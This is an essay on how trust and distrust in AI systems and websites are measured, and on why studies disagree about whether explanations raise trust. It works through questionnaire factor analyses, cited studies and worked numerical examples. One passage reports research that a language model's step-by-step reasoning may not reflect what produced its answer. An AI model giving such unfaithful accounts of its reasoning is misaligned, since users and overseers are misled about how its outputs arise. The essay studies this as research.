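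Researchers have had a similar dispute about the PANAS. Scharowski and colleagues note that its designers maintain that positive and negative feelings are independent dimensions, despite their names. Green, Goldman and Salovey challenged this view in 1993. They measured people's moods with several answer formats so they could correct for answering habits as well as random error. After these corrections, correlations between good and bad moods that had seemed close to 0 were close to −1.

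The choice of words matters in this dispute too. The positive feelings on the PANAS are energetic, such as being enthusiastic, active and alert, while the negative ones are forms of distress. Someone dozing contentedly in a hammock has neither, but it would be strange to conclude from this that feeling good and feeling bad are unrelated.

### Deceptive is not the opposite of reliable

The TPA's wording may have the same problem. Three of its five distrust items are about deception, underhandedness or suspicion, including suspicion of the system's intent, while its trust items are mostly about whether the system works. A car that fails to slow down for a pedestrian is unreliable, but few people would call it underhanded. Participants who saw it could rate its reliability low and still disagree about whether it was deceptive. Low trust scores would then not always accompany high distrust scores,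 even if "reliable" and "unreliable", or "honest" and "deceptive", were perfect opposites.

The loadings partly support this explanation. When Scharowski and colleagues put all the items on one factor, the loading for being wary of the AI fell only from 0.82 to 0.75, while the loading for being underhanded fell from 0.68 to 0.48. Wariness, which can concern any kind of failure, was much closer to being the opposite of trust. In the exploratory analysis by McGrath and colleagues, the wariness item was also the only one related to both factors, with loadings of 0.40 and 0.48.

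The domain objection, that a person can trust a colleague's research but not his presentations, applies here too. A chatbot user may trust the chatbot to work properly but distrust its maker's intentions. Two factors would describe her questionnaire answers well, but those factors would be competence and honesty, and each could run from distrust to trust.

Item content is unlikely to fully explain how the items group. The statement that the system has integrity concerns honesty, but it loads with the trust items (0.75). This may be because it is worded positively, or because people regard integrity as part of trust.

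### The reply to the wording objection

Scharowski and colleagues accept that wording could explain their two factors. They point out that the same thing has happened with questionnaires about usability and website appearance. The System Usability Scale, for example, was supposed to measure one thing, but its positive and negative items formed separate factors. Researchers still recommended treating it as one scale, because no theory of usability justified separating the two.

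Scharowski and colleagues reply that there is such a theory for trust. Luhmann and Lewicki argued that trust and distrust are separate dimensions long before anyone ran a factor analysis on the TPA. Scharowski and colleagues think the structure of a psychological attitude is ultimately a question for theory, not statistics.

This is a good reason not to dismiss the two factors as an accident of wording. But if researchers need the theory to interpret the factors as trust and distrust, they cannot also use the factors as independent evidence for the theory. Someone who began with the one-dimensional view could attribute the same results to wording.

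The advice to report two scores is sensible whichever view is right, because readers can combine the scores later but cannot recover them from a single composite.

### A questionnaire that could decide

To separate wording from subject, a questionnaire would need positive and negative statements about both trust and distrust. It could include these four, for example:

| | Plain statement | Negated statement |
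|---|---|---|
| Trust | I am confident in the AI's answers. | I am not confident in the AI's answers. |
| Distrust | I am suspicious of the AI's answers. | I am not suspicious of the AI's answers. |

The TPA has only the plain statements. With all four, the two explanations lead to different predictions. Suppose that, without random error, the correlation between being confident and being suspicious is −0.70. The reason might be one attitude and a habit of giving high ratings, or two attitudes and no such habit.

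| Correlation between | One attitude and a habit | Two attitudes, no habit |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and suspicious | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| Confident and not confident | −0.70 | −1.00 |
| Confident and not suspicious | 1.00 | 0.70 |

Only the second and third rows can distinguish between the explanations, but the TPA provides data only for the first. If people are no more consistent about "confident" and "not confident" than about "confident" and "suspicious", a second attitude is unnecessary to explain their answers. If they are much more consistent, the habit cannot fully explain their answers.

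Real answers would probably show some of both. Researchers could then fit a model with separate factors for trust, distrust and the habit, and estimate the correlation between trust and distrust with the habit removed. They should also allow for people who overlook the word "not" and so give similar answers to a statement and its negation. Each cell of the questionnaire would need several statements, in an order that varied from person to person.

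All the statements would have to be about the same thing. A second set could ask whether the AI is reliable, unreliable, honest or deceptive. If answers about "unreliable" were almost the exact opposite of answers about "reliable" but only loosely related to answers about "deceptive", the TPA's two factors would reflect its mixture of subjects more than any difference between trust and distrust.

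Participants should also judge the same system, preferably one that gives them reasons both to trust and to distrust it, such as a chatbot that answers most questions well but sometimes invents a reference. If the chatbot were always right or always wrong, few people would have reasons for both, and a strong negative correlation would be little evidence about whether trust and distrust can coexist.

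## Do trust and distrust have different causes and effects?

People's answers to trust and distrust items can fall into two groups just because the items are worded differently. Some researchers therefore test whether trust and distrust have different causes and different effects on behavior. If they do, distrust is unlikely to be just the reverse of trust.

### How the test works

Suppose someone records how full 100 water tanks are and, separately, how empty they are. Rain must reduce emptiness by the same amount that it increases fullness. If rain raised the recorded fullness without lowering the recorded emptiness, the two records could not be about the same thing.

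Similarly, if distrust is trust reversed, anything that correlates with trust at 0.5 should correlate with distrust at −0.5, apart from error. The mood correlations that Scharowski and colleagues reported were a version of this test. It can be a stronger test than grouping items because it can use facts from outside the questionnaire. The wording of an item doesn't affect whether a website displays customer reviews or whether someone gives the site her card number.

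However, a single scale can also have different causes at its two ends. Every restaurant can be rated on one scale from terrible to excellent. A diner who finds a cockroach in her soup will rate the restaurant terrible, but nobody rates a restaurant excellent because the soup had no cockroach in it. A remarkable sauce can make a restaurant excellent, but its absence doesn't make a restaurant terrible.

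In the neutral-zone model, each person has a single score from −1 to 1, but a researcher could also find one cause that affects only distrust and another that affects only trust. For example, if bad news moves someone from −0.1 to −0.4, her distrust rises by 0.3 and her trust stays at zero. If good news moves someone else from 0.1 to 0.4, only his trust changes.

A better test compares people whose trust exceeds their distrust by the same amount. The difference is 2 for someone with a trust of 6 and a distrust of 4, and also for someone with a trust of 4 and a distrust of 2. If only the difference matters, these people should act alike on average, even if a change in the difference has more effect at some levels than at others. If people with the higher pair of scores acted differently, for example by buying from a seller but paying extra for insurance, that would be hard to explain with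 a single scale.

### One cause and one outcome

In *Are Trust and Distrust Distinct Constructs?*, Benamati, Serva and Fuller (2006) surveyed over 500 students at two American universities about online banking. Perceived trustworthiness was associated with more trust and less distrust. Trust was associated with a stronger intention to use online banking, and distrust with a weaker one. They concluded that trust and distrust are distinct.

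We cannot tell from these results whether trust and distrust are separate attitudes, because the researchers tested the same cause and the same outcome for both. Trust and distrust were related to that cause and outcome in opposite directions, as they would be if one were the reverse of the other.

The researchers also compared how strongly trust and distrust predicted students' intentions, and found that "trust overwhelmed distrust". A single attitude could produce this result if the trust items measured it more accurately than the distrust items did. Suppose the true attitude correlates at 0.6 with the intention to use online banking, and that the trust score has a reliability of 0.9 and the distrust score a reliability of 0.6. A regression, which estimates how much each score predicts the intention when the other stays the same, would give trust a weight of about 0.49 and distrust a weight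 of only −0.10, although both scores measure the same attitude.

### Distrust and risky decisions

McKnight and Choudhury (2006), in *Distrust and Trust in B2C E-Commerce*, used a wider range of causes and outcomes. They asked 571 American undergraduates about a legal advice website and analysed the answers of 405, after removing those who had skipped questions or rushed. They measured trust as willingness to depend on the site and distrust as unwillingness to do so. They also took separate measures of students' willingness and unwillingness to follow the site's advice, buy from it and share personal information with it.

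| Correlation with | Trust | Distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to follow advice | 0.63 | −0.54 |
| Unwillingness to follow advice | −0.51 | 0.68 |
| Willingness to buy | 0.34 | −0.33 |
| Unwillingness to buy | −0.28 | 0.38 |
| Willingness to share information | 0.41 | −0.39 |
| Unwillingness to share information | −0.27 | 0.48 |

Trust was the better predictor of willingness to follow advice, while distrust was the better predictor of all three kinds of unwillingness. Trust and distrust predicted willingness to buy and to share information about equally well. McKnight and Choudhury had expected this, because buying and sharing information are riskier than following advice, and they think distrust involves emotions, such as fear, that matter more when there is something to lose.

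Most of the pattern could come from wording. The distrust items were made by negating trust items and adding a word for a negative emotion. For example, an item saying that the site would do its best to help became one about feeling apprehensive about whether it would. The unwillingness items were also negative, so a habit of giving high ratings would strengthen the correlations between items worded alike and weaken the others. If both attitudes had a true correlation of 0.59 in size with following advice, and the habit added or subtracted 0.07, the correlations would be 0.66 in size for items worded alike and 0.52 for the others. The actual sizes are 0.63 and 0.68 for items worded alike, and 0.54 and 0.51 for the others.

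McKnight and Choudhury compared the sizes of the correlations, ignoring their signs, and thought this showed that the distrust items were not merely reversed trust items. But ignoring the signs does not remove the effect of a habit of answering that influences both sets of items.

One way to reduce it is to average each attitude's correlations with willingness and unwillingness. The trust score was also less reliable than the distrust score (0.83 against 0.95). Dividing each average by the square root of that score's reliability corrects for this. McKnight and Choudhury do not make this calculation, but they report the figures needed for it.

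| Average size of correlation, corrected | Trust | Distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Following advice | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Buying | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Sharing information | 0.37 | 0.45 |

Trust and distrust now predict following advice equally well and buying almost equally well, but distrust still predicts sharing information somewhat better. Students who thought it risky to give information to websites were less willing to share it with this one (−0.19), but this belief had little relation to buying (−0.07) or following advice (−0.03). So distrust had its largest advantage where perceived risk mattered most, as the researchers' theory predicts. But three outcomes are too few to establish a trend, and the students only said what they would do.

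McKnight and Choudhury cite a similar result from their 2004 study with Kacmar, which concerned people's general disposition to trust or distrust others, not their attitude to a particular website. Disposition to trust better predicted the less risky outcomes, and disposition to distrust better predicted the riskier one. Because the study had only one riskier outcome, some other feature of that outcome could explain the difference.

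Even if distrust predicts risky decisions better than trust does, the two could still be opposite ends of a single scale with uneven effects. Suppose moving from neutral to moderate distrust makes people much less willing to give a site their address, while moving from neutral to moderate trust makes them only slightly more willing. Distrust scores would then be the better predictor, because distrust items are good at distinguishing between people on the negative side of the scale, where differences affect willingness most.

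### Incompetence, malevolence and deceit

Researchers have also looked for separate causes of trust and distrust in people's beliefs about the other party. Moody, Lowry and Galletta (2015), in *It's Complicated*, divide distrusting beliefs about an organisation into three kinds: that it lacks the ability to do what is needed (incompetence), that it intends harm (malevolence), and that it is dishonest and inclined to give false information (deceit). These are the negative counterparts of the ability, benevolence and integrity in Mayer and colleagues' model.

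A shop that doesn't care about its customers lacks benevolence, but it isn't malevolent unless it wants to harm them. A single scale with a neutral zone can represent this difference.

The review *Distrust* (2023) argues that beliefs about ability, benevolence and integrity leave out the clash of values that Sitkin and Roth saw as the source of distrust. Two companies may agree about protecting the environment but disagree about whether bribery is acceptable when there is no other way into a market. The company that objects to bribery may distrust the other even if the other is competent, bears it no ill will and is open about the bribes. This is a good reason to ask about values too, but the answers could also run along a single scale, from shared to opposed.

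The review also finds that researchers have proposed very similar causes for trust and distrust: the person's general disposition, the other party's characteristics, the relationship between them, the matter at stake and the institutions around them. If the same kinds of things cause both attitudes, evidence for two dimensions has to come from differences in how those causes produce trust and distrust.

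### Reasons people give

Another way to find causes is to ask people about occasions when they trusted or distrusted something. In *Trust and distrust on the web* (2015), Seckler, Heinz and colleagues used an online survey to collect reports of visits to websites. Distrust was mostly associated with problems of graphics and structure, such as a complicated layout or a site being hard to use, while trust was associated with social factors, such as reviews or a friend's recommendation. In her dissertation, *User Research in Human-Computer Interaction* (2015), Heinz adds that signs of security mattered for trust, and calls the study exploratory.

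People seldom say they trusted a site because its menus worked, just as they seldom praise a restaurant for having no cockroaches. A lack of reviews is also easier to overlook than a bad layout. If some features mostly prevent distrust and others mostly earn trust, people would give different reasons at the two ends of a single scale.

The answers also depend on how researchers describe a feature. In a pilot study by Moody and colleagues, 44 students described trustworthy and untrustworthy online sellers. The most common warning sign was poor security, with 13 mentions, followed by poor design, with 12. So people may mention security as a reason for trust when it is present and a reason for distrust when it is missing.

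Thielsch, Meeßen and Hertel (2018), in *Trust and distrust in information systems at the workplace*, used interviews and then a questionnaire. In the interviews, they asked 30 professionals, each from a different organisation, about times they had trusted or distrusted a computer system at work, such as one for customer or patient records. The interviewees described 57 cases of trust and 54 of distrust, and gave 134 reasons for trust and 87 for distrust.

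| Reason | Share of reasons for trust | Share of reasons for distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability or unreliability | 25% | 52% |
| People who use or manage the system | 12% | 29% |
| Information about the system and involvement in its introduction, or too little of these | 17% | 6% |
| Built-in checks and backups, or too few of these | 15% | 2% |
| Trust in technology generally | 9% | 0% |

Unreliability was the main reason people gave for distrust, while their reasons for trust were more varied. The difference was clearest with checks and backups, which people mentioned 20 times as a reason for trust, while they mentioned insufficient ones only twice as a reason for distrust. Perhaps an employee doesn't notice that a system has no backup until her work disappears, and then she blames the system's unreliability.

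The figures for people have another explanation. Some interviewees trusted the system but distrusted the colleagues who entered the data. Their trust and distrust had different causes because they had different targets, so these cases are not evidence that trust and distrust of the same thing have different causes.

In the questionnaire of 179 professionals, the system's reliability and the credibility of its information were the two most important predictors of both trust and distrust. Interviewees had not mentioned credibility, which suggests that the reasons people remember do not include everything that affects their trust or distrust.

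The effects in Thielsch and colleagues' study were mostly opposites too, which a single scale could explain. In the interviews, people most often said that trusting a system had improved their performance and that distrusting one had reduced it. The feeling they mentioned most often was security in cases of trust and insecurity in cases of distrust. In the questionnaire, respondents rated well-being and performance higher for cases of trust, and strain higher for cases of distrust.

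### Trust and distrust in the brain

In *What Does the Brain Tell Us About Trust and Distrust?* (2010), Dimoka looked for differences in brain activity between trust and distrust. She used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of activity in parts of the brain. Fifteen people lay in a scanner for about 34 minutes and answered questions about four online sellers. She had designed each seller's profile to produce a different combination of high or low trust and high or low distrust.

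In Dimoka's study, trust was associated with activity in the caudate nucleus, the putamen and parts of the frontal cortex, while distrust was associated with activity in the amygdala and the insular cortex. Dimoka concluded that the two are distinct and involve different brain processes.

The statistical evidence for these locations is fairly weak. The study had few participants, and the analysis used a 5% significance threshold without correcting for multiple comparisons. At that threshold, 20 independent comparisons where there was no real effect would produce one false positive on average.

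Even if the brain locations are right, they do not show that trust and distrust are two dimensions. The skin has separate nerve cells for detecting warmth and cold, but temperature is one dimension. The brain could likewise respond to good and bad prospects in different regions and then combine the results into one expectation about a seller.

Inferring an attitude from an active brain region is also risky, because each region takes part in many kinds of mental activity. The amygdala responds to frightening things, but also to other things that are important or new. Activity there while someone considers a seller might mean that she distrusts him, or only that something in his profile caught her attention.

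Another complication is that some distrust items asked about harm or fraud, while some trust items asked whether the seller would care about the buyer's well-being. Reading about fraud might affect the brain differently from reading about care, whoever the seller is. Comparing answers to the same question about different sellers would avoid this problem, but comparing questions about sellers with neutral instructions to press a button would not.

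Moody and colleagues report that in Dimoka's auction study, only distrusting beliefs predicted price premiums, the extra amounts that some sellers can charge for the same goods. In the online banking survey, trust was a much stronger predictor than distrust. Perhaps distrust matters more when people deal with an unfamiliar seller than when they choose a bank. But as in the banking example, if trust and distrust are one attitude, whichever set of items measures it better will seem to matter more.

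### Mixed feelings about an online shop

Of these studies, Moody and colleagues' comes closest to directly comparing one scale with two. They asked American students to imagine buying a pack of batteries from a website, and 513 gave usable answers. Each saw one of eight versions of the site, chosen at random. One version was normal, four had many warning signs, such as hostile reviews, spelling mistakes or the wrong product picture, and three had about a third as many.

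The students then rated the seller's competence, benevolence and integrity, and its incompetence, malevolence and deceit. They also reported their trusting intentions, such as whether they would buy, and their ambivalence towards the seller.

Moody and colleagues compared three ways of predicting these answers. The first used only the differences between opposing ratings, such as competence minus incompetence, in line with a one-dimensional theory. The second used all six ratings separately. The third, polynomial regression, also used the square of each rating and the product of each opposing pair, which allows for curved effects and for the effect of one rating to depend on its opposite. The table shows what share of the variation in the answers each method explained.

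| Method | Trusting intentions | Ambivalence |
|---|---|---|
| Differences | 74.0% | 10.9% |
| Separate ratings | 74.7% | 11.9% |
| Separate ratings with squares and products | 76.1% | 34.2% |

Both improvements for trusting intentions were statistically significant, and the researchers took them as support for separating trust from distrust. But the three differences alone explained 74.0% of the variation, and using the six ratings instead added less than one percentage point. In the second method, competence had a weight of 0.44 and incompetence −0.51, while benevolence had 0.17 and malevolence −0.22. The weights in each pair are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign, as expected if the pair forms a single scale.

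The results for ambivalence look much more favourable to two dimensions, because the third method explained almost three times as much as the second. But a single scale could also produce this result if its effect on ambivalence is curved. People at either end of the scale have made up their minds about a seller, while people in the middle may feel torn. Ambivalence would then be highest near the middle, and a method that fits only straight lines would miss most of this pattern.

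The third method allows for such a curve. If *C* is competence and *I* is incompetence, the square of their difference is

(*C* − *I*)² = *C*² − 2*CI* + *I*²

Moody and colleagues added these same squares and product. They compared curved effects of two scores with straight-line effects of a single difference score. A fairer comparison would also allow the difference score to have a curved effect.

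The results also did not match the theory that high trust and high distrust together create ambivalence. For competence and incompetence, ambivalence was highest when both ratings were close to average, and it fell when either was very high. In the fitted curves, ambivalence rose when integrity and deceit were both high, and rose less when benevolence and malevolence were both high, but none of the squares or products of those ratings was statistically significant. Only the square of incompetence was significant, although the ratings overlap so much that their effects are hard to separate.

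Some of the study's more surprising findings concern sellers outside the range of the students' scores. For example, Moody and colleagues suggest that very incompetent sellers can attract as much trust as very competent ones, which they call puzzling. But the fitted curve turns upwards only after its lowest point, which is about 7 units from zero on competence and 4 on incompetence, while the actual scores ranged from about −1.5 to 1.9.

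Their own theory is also closer to a single scale than their conclusion suggests. They think a buyer may believe that a seller means well but is careless, if it has good ratings and a product description full of errors. But they don't think she will believe it is both competent and incompetent. If her order arrives broken, she won't call the seller "mostly" competent just because it got the address right. She therefore has one score each for competence, goodwill and honesty, much like the separate scores for each domain that the one-dimensional view allows.

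### Which findings survive

The finding that people trust and distrust for different reasons holds if it is only about which features stand out to them. It is useful to designers even if trust and distrust lie on a single scale. For example, fixing a confusing layout may stop visitors from distrusting a website without giving them a reason to trust it.

Distrust may also matter more for risky decisions, but the evidence is limited. It would be more convincing if participants risked something of their own, for example by spending real money with four sellers like Dimoka's. Comparing the seller high in both trust and distrust with the one low in both would be most informative, because trust minus distrust is about the same for each. If people consistently treated these two sellers differently, trust minus distrust could not by itself explain their choices.

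Participants would also know more about the first seller than about the second, and might treat the two differently for that reason. The researchers would need to make the profiles equally informative, or at least ask participants how sure they were of their judgements.

Researchers would also have to define distrust separately from its effects. In their review, Guo and colleagues list monitoring as both a form of distrust and a consequence of it, and being monitored as a cause. If researchers count checking a seller's references as part of distrust, they cannot also use it as evidence that distrust has effects of its own.

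## Why do studies disagree about whether explanations increase trust?

Studies in explainable AI have found that explanations can raise people's trust in a system, lower it or leave it unchanged, although researchers often expect them to raise it. Peters and Visser suggest that explanations affect trust and distrust separately, so researchers who use a single scale miss part of the effect. Several other reasons for the disagreement are possible, and most do not require treating distrust as a second dimension.

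### The hypothesis and the evidence

In *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* (2021), Kästner, Langer and colleagues named the explainability-trust hypothesis: "Explainability is a suitable means for facilitating trust in a stakeholder." A stakeholder might be a loan officer who uses a program to assess applications. If the program explains that it rejected an applicant because of his unpaid debts, and she would have rejected him for the same reason, she has a reason to trust the program.

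Kästner and colleagues quote 12 papers that assert a link between explanations and trust, and five others that are more cautious and refer only to an appropriate level of trust. The experiments they cite had mixed results. Two found that explanations increased trust. Kizilcec found that too much information reduced it, while Papenmeier and colleagues found that explanations either made no difference or reduced it.

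Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies from 2017 to 2024 and found an average correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust. They call this both "moderate" and "weak", but it is weak by the convention they cite. If half the people in an experiment received explanations, a correlation of 0.20 would mean that their average trust was about 0.4 standard deviations higher than the other half's, or perhaps half a point on a seven-point questionnaire.

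With an effect this small, chance alone would make studies disagree. If the true correlation is 0.20, an experiment with 100 participants has only about an even chance of producing a statistically significant result, so two researchers could run the same experiment and reach opposite conclusions about whether explanations increase trust.

But the results varied more than chance can explain. Atf and Lewis estimate that about 78% of the variation in results came from real differences between the studies. The variance of these real differences was 0.009, so their standard deviation was about 0.095. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, about 95% of them should lie in the range

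0.196 ± 1.96 × 0.095, or from about 0.01 to 0.38

This range, which Atf and Lewis do not calculate, suggests that the studies disagree mainly about how strongly trust is associated with explainability. On these figures, explanations should lower average trust in few settings.

This conclusion depends on which kinds of study were averaged. In an experiment, researchers give explanations to some people and not to others. In a survey, they may ask people to rate a system's explanations and their trust in it, and someone who likes the system may rate both highly. A single pooled figure for all 90 studies cannot show how much of the correlation comes from explanations changing people's trust. The studies also measured trust differently, 60 with questionnaires and 30 with methods such as interviews and observation.

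Later studies still disagree. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), people with expertise in sleep recordings used AI to find brief disturbances in sleep. Their average trust in the AI was 7.3 without explanations and 8.8 with them, which was higher than their confidence in their own unaided work (8.4). *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) found that only one of two kinds of explanation made people rely on an AI significantly more.

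### Two functions of explanations

An explanation can show why an output is right or why it is wrong. Peters and Visser illustrate this with LIME, a method that estimates which parts of an input mattered most to an AI system's output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who introduced LIME in 2016, deliberately trained a bad program to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. In the training photographs the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not, so the program learned to recognise snow.

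Ribeiro and colleagues showed some of the program's answers to 27 students who had studied machine learning, and 10 trusted the program. The researchers then added explanations that marked the parts of each photograph the program had used. Once the students could see that it was using the snow, only 3 still trusted it.

These explanations helped the students by reducing their trust in a program that did not deserve it, though they failed if the purpose of explanations is to increase trust. Rudin and colleagues, quoted by Atf and Lewis, similarly say that models people can understand may cause distrust as well as trust, because they let users judge which is appropriate.

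Peters and Visser think researchers often recognise that explanations can expose bad programs as well as build trust when they describe a particular method, but forget the first function when they discuss explanations in general. Ribeiro and colleagues, for instance, showed that LIME could expose a bad program, yet also described explanations as important for "getting humans to trust" machine learning.

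Explanations can also improve people's reasons for trusting a system without changing how much they trust it. For example, the user who trusted a program because of its attractive interface might learn from its explanations that it works sensibly. She might rate her trust 5 out of 7 both before and after, but she would now have a better reason for it. Kästner and colleagues argue that developers should care more about giving people such reasons than about raising their trust.

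### How trust and distrust could cancel out

Peters and Visser propose that explanations may influence both trust and distrust. If so, measuring the two separately could help explain the conflicting results.

Suppose a bank adds explanations to its loan program. Most of them show that the program uses sensible information, and the loan officers' average trust rises from 4 to 4.5. A few show that it also considers an applicant's postcode, and their average distrust rises from 3 to 3.7. The composite score that many users of the TPA scale report is

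before: (7 × 4 + 5 × (8 − 3)) / 12 = 53 / 12 ≈ 4.42

after: (7 × 4.5 + 5 × (8 − 3.7)) / 12 = 53 / 12 ≈ 4.42

The explanations have raised both trust and distrust, but the composite score is unchanged. It would have gone up if distrust had risen less, and down if distrust had risen more.

| | Trust | Distrust | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.42 |
| Explanations expose few problems | 4.5 | 3.3 | 4.58 |
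| Explanations expose some problems | 4.5 | 3.7 | 4.42 |
| Explanations expose many problems | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.25 |

Researchers who each ran one of these three experiments and reported only the composite would disagree about whether explanations increase trust, even though trust rose by half a point in all three. The proposal can therefore account for positive, neutral and negative results.

However, this cancellation can happen only in a score that combines trust and distrust. If researchers had asked only the trust questions, they would have found the same increase of 0.5 in every experiment. Cancellation therefore cannot explain why a questionnaire with only trust items sometimes shows no increase, and it cannot directly explain conflicting results about behaviour.

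### Differences in what researchers measure

Some studies may disagree because they measure different things and call them all trust. *Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Ueno, Sawa and colleagues, 2022) reviewed research on trust in AI and found that most of it did not use an established model of trust.

Even the evidence against the explainability-trust hypothesis includes studies of attitudes other than trust. Kästner and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations did not change healthcare professionals' views of how just automated scheduling decisions were. They count this against the hypothesis because people who think a system is just also tend to trust it. But a nurse could trust a program to cover every shift and still think it unjust that she has to work every Sunday.

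A trust questionnaire can also measure things other than trust in the system being tested. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested explanations of a program that suggests which settings to try next in a search for the best combination. Explanations given as rules, pictures or ordinary language each raised the total score on a trust questionnaire, and rules raised the average total from 56.4 to 59.9.

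Part of that increase came from questions about how familiar people are with similar systems and how inclined they are to trust automation in general, rather than about their trust in the program. The average scores for each group of questions suggest that these two topics contributed about two fifths of the increase. A researcher who left them out would have found a smaller effect.

Researchers who define trust differently can interpret the same behaviour differently. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, draw on an account of "trust as anti-monitoring", in which trusting a system involves relying on it without monitoring it. Suppose a doctor accepts more of a system's diagnoses because she can now read its explanation of each one. Someone who equates trust with reliance would say her trust has increased. On the anti-monitoring account, her reading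 of the explanations suggests she does not fully trust the system yet.

The difference between attitudes and behaviour matters because researchers measure both. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) covered 65 papers on how to make people's trust in AI appropriate. About 40% compared a system's capabilities with people's beliefs about it, usually by asking them to rate their trust. About 26% measured behaviour, such as how often people accepted the AI's advice, and about 20% used both approaches. The review mentions one study, by Zhang and colleagues, that used both and got different results from each.

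*Improving understanding and trust in AI* illustrates how hard it can be to infer trust from reliance. It tested counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have led to a different output. For example, the explanation for a rejected loan might be that the program would have approved it if the applicant had earned £30,000. Some participants received a single value like this, and others received a range. Only those who received ranges relied on the AI significantly more than participants who received no explanations.

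That difference disappeared when the researchers hid important information about the cases. All the groups, including the one without explanations, then relied on the AI in most scenarios. Perhaps they had little other information to use. If so, hiding the information increased their reliance without increasing their trust.

Explanations may also have little effect because people base their trust on something else. Atf and Lewis describe a study in Vienna of an app that showed residents their carbon footprints. Detailed breakdowns of the calculations made little difference to what people thought of the app. They trusted it largely because they believed researchers had made it, not a company seeking profit.

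### Poor explanations and low stakes

An explanation that people cannot understand gives them no new reason to trust or distrust the system. Kästner and colleagues point out that many methods produce explanations too technical for laypeople. They also note that some people already trust automated systems a great deal, so explanations can't increase their trust much.

Other explanations are easy to understand but inaccurate. Atf and Lewis cite Turpin's finding that when a language model sets out its reasoning step by step, the steps may not reflect what led to its answer. According to *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023), a review of papers on AI ethics, many researchers assume that explainability builds trust but rarely discuss whether the explanations are accurate.

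A bad explanation can still persuade people, so increased trust is not always a sign that an explanation has worked. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* cites research suggesting that explanations can make people rely more on an AI's predictions even when those predictions are wrong. In the study of sleep recordings, one participant's poor results suggested that they trusted the AI too much.

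Studies may disagree because the explanations they test differ in quality. A confusing explanation may change nothing, a persuasive one may increase trust whether or not the output is right, and an accurate one may reduce trust in a bad system. A single scale from distrust to trust can represent all of these effects.

Low stakes are another possible problem, because trust involves risk. Of the 46 user studies that Mehrotra and colleagues examined, 78% included some element of risk. In 46%, people could only gain or lose points, and in 22%, their pay depended partly on how well they did. Only one study used a dangerous task, taking apart large batteries for recycling. Mehrotra and colleagues argue that it is hard to say participants showed trust if they had nothing to lose.

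Some experiments may find no effect because their participants risk nothing. These participants may not bother to read the explanations, or may rate the system highly because they like its design. It is less clear why low stakes would make explanations reduce trust, so low stakes probably account for only part of the disagreement.

### Averaging over right and wrong outputs

Even good explanations and a suitable measure of trust can produce a result of zero if researchers average over right and wrong outputs. Suppose a loan program gives the right recommendation in 80% of cases. A loan officer rates how much she trusts each recommendation, using a single scale from distrust to trust. Explanations raise her rating by 0.25 points when the recommendation is right and lower it by 1 point when it is wrong. The average change is

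0.8 × 0.25 − 0.2 × 1 = 0

Explanations do what they should when they lead a user to trust correct recommendations more and incorrect ones less. If these changes cancel out, a researcher who looked only at the user's average trust rating would conclude that the explanations had no effect.

The average effect of the same explanations on trust would depend on how often the program was right. If it were right 90% of the time, average trust would rise by 0.9 × 0.25 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.125. If it were right only 60% of the time, average trust would fall by 0.25. Researchers who tested the same kind of explanation on these two programs could therefore disagree about its effect, even though the loan officer's trust always rose by 0.25 when the program was right and fell by 1 when it was wrong.

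I chose no real-world values for these changes; they simply make the average come out at zero.

 Any mixture of right and wrong outputs pulls the average towards zero if explanations help people tell them apart.

*Distrust in (X)AI* asks how a one-dimensional model could allow for explanations that increase both trust and distrust. The domain objection applies here too. If the increases concern different recommendations, one dimension is enough, because the loan officer's score can go up for some recommendations and down for others. A second dimension is needed only if an explanation increases both her trust in and her distrust of the same recommendation.

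Averaging can also hide a harmful effect. Suppose a persuasive explanation raises the loan officer's trust by 0.25 points whether the recommendation is right or wrong. Her average trust then rises by 0.25, which looks better than the zero change in the first example. But she is no better at telling good recommendations from bad ones, and she may now accept more bad ones.

### What happens when researchers measure distrust

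Few researchers have collected the data needed to test whether trust and distrust cancel out. Scharowski and colleagues, citing the review by Ueno and colleagues, say that only 6% of papers on human-AI interaction measured and reported distrust. *Distrust in (X)AI* reports that a February 2023 search of the ACM Digital Library, a database of computing research, found 280 publications on trust in AI but only six on distrust.

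*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) reports both trust and distrust from an experiment on explanations. Participants made decisions about loan applications with the help of AI systems, including one the researchers called the "Good AI", and then rated their trust.

| Type of explanation | Average trust |
|---|---|
| None | 2.98 |
| Basic | 3.51 |
| Contextual | 3.87 |
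| Interactive | 4.22 |

Participants with interactive explanations reported the most trust and the least distrust, particularly when they used the Good AI. This is what we would expect if trust and distrust were opposite ends of a single scale. The two attitudes could have cancelled out only if distrust had risen along with trust.

The result is not strong evidence against Peters and Visser, however, because explanations of a good system expose few faults and so give people little reason to distrust it more. The effect was also unusually large. Trust was about 1.8 standard deviations higher with interactive explanations than with none, more than four times the typical difference implied by the meta-analysis. Other researchers would need to repeat the experiment before anyone could rely much on the result.

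### Results that would favour each account

A better test would use a program that makes some mistakes, with explanations that help people notice them. Researchers could give the explanations to a random half of the participants. Everyone would rate how much they trust and distrust individual recommendations, and then the program as a whole. If the program were right 80% of the time, the two main accounts would predict different changes.

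| Rating | Trust and distrust change separately | One scale, averaged over outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations | Trust rises more than distrust falls | Trust rises and distrust falls equally |
| Wrong recommendations | Distrust rises more than trust falls | Distrust rises and trust falls equally |
| Average of all recommendations | Both rise | Neither changes |

The last row assumes the same changes as the earlier examples. Ratings of the whole program would be harder to interpret, because trust and distrust could both rise even if people had only one attitude to each recommendation.

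The clearest evidence for two dimensions would come from an explanation that gave people reasons both to trust and to distrust the same recommendation. For example, the program might recommend rejecting an applicant and list his unpaid debts and his postcode as the reasons. If loan officers who saw this explanation reported both more trust and more distrust in the recommendation than those who did not, a single scale could not represent the difference.

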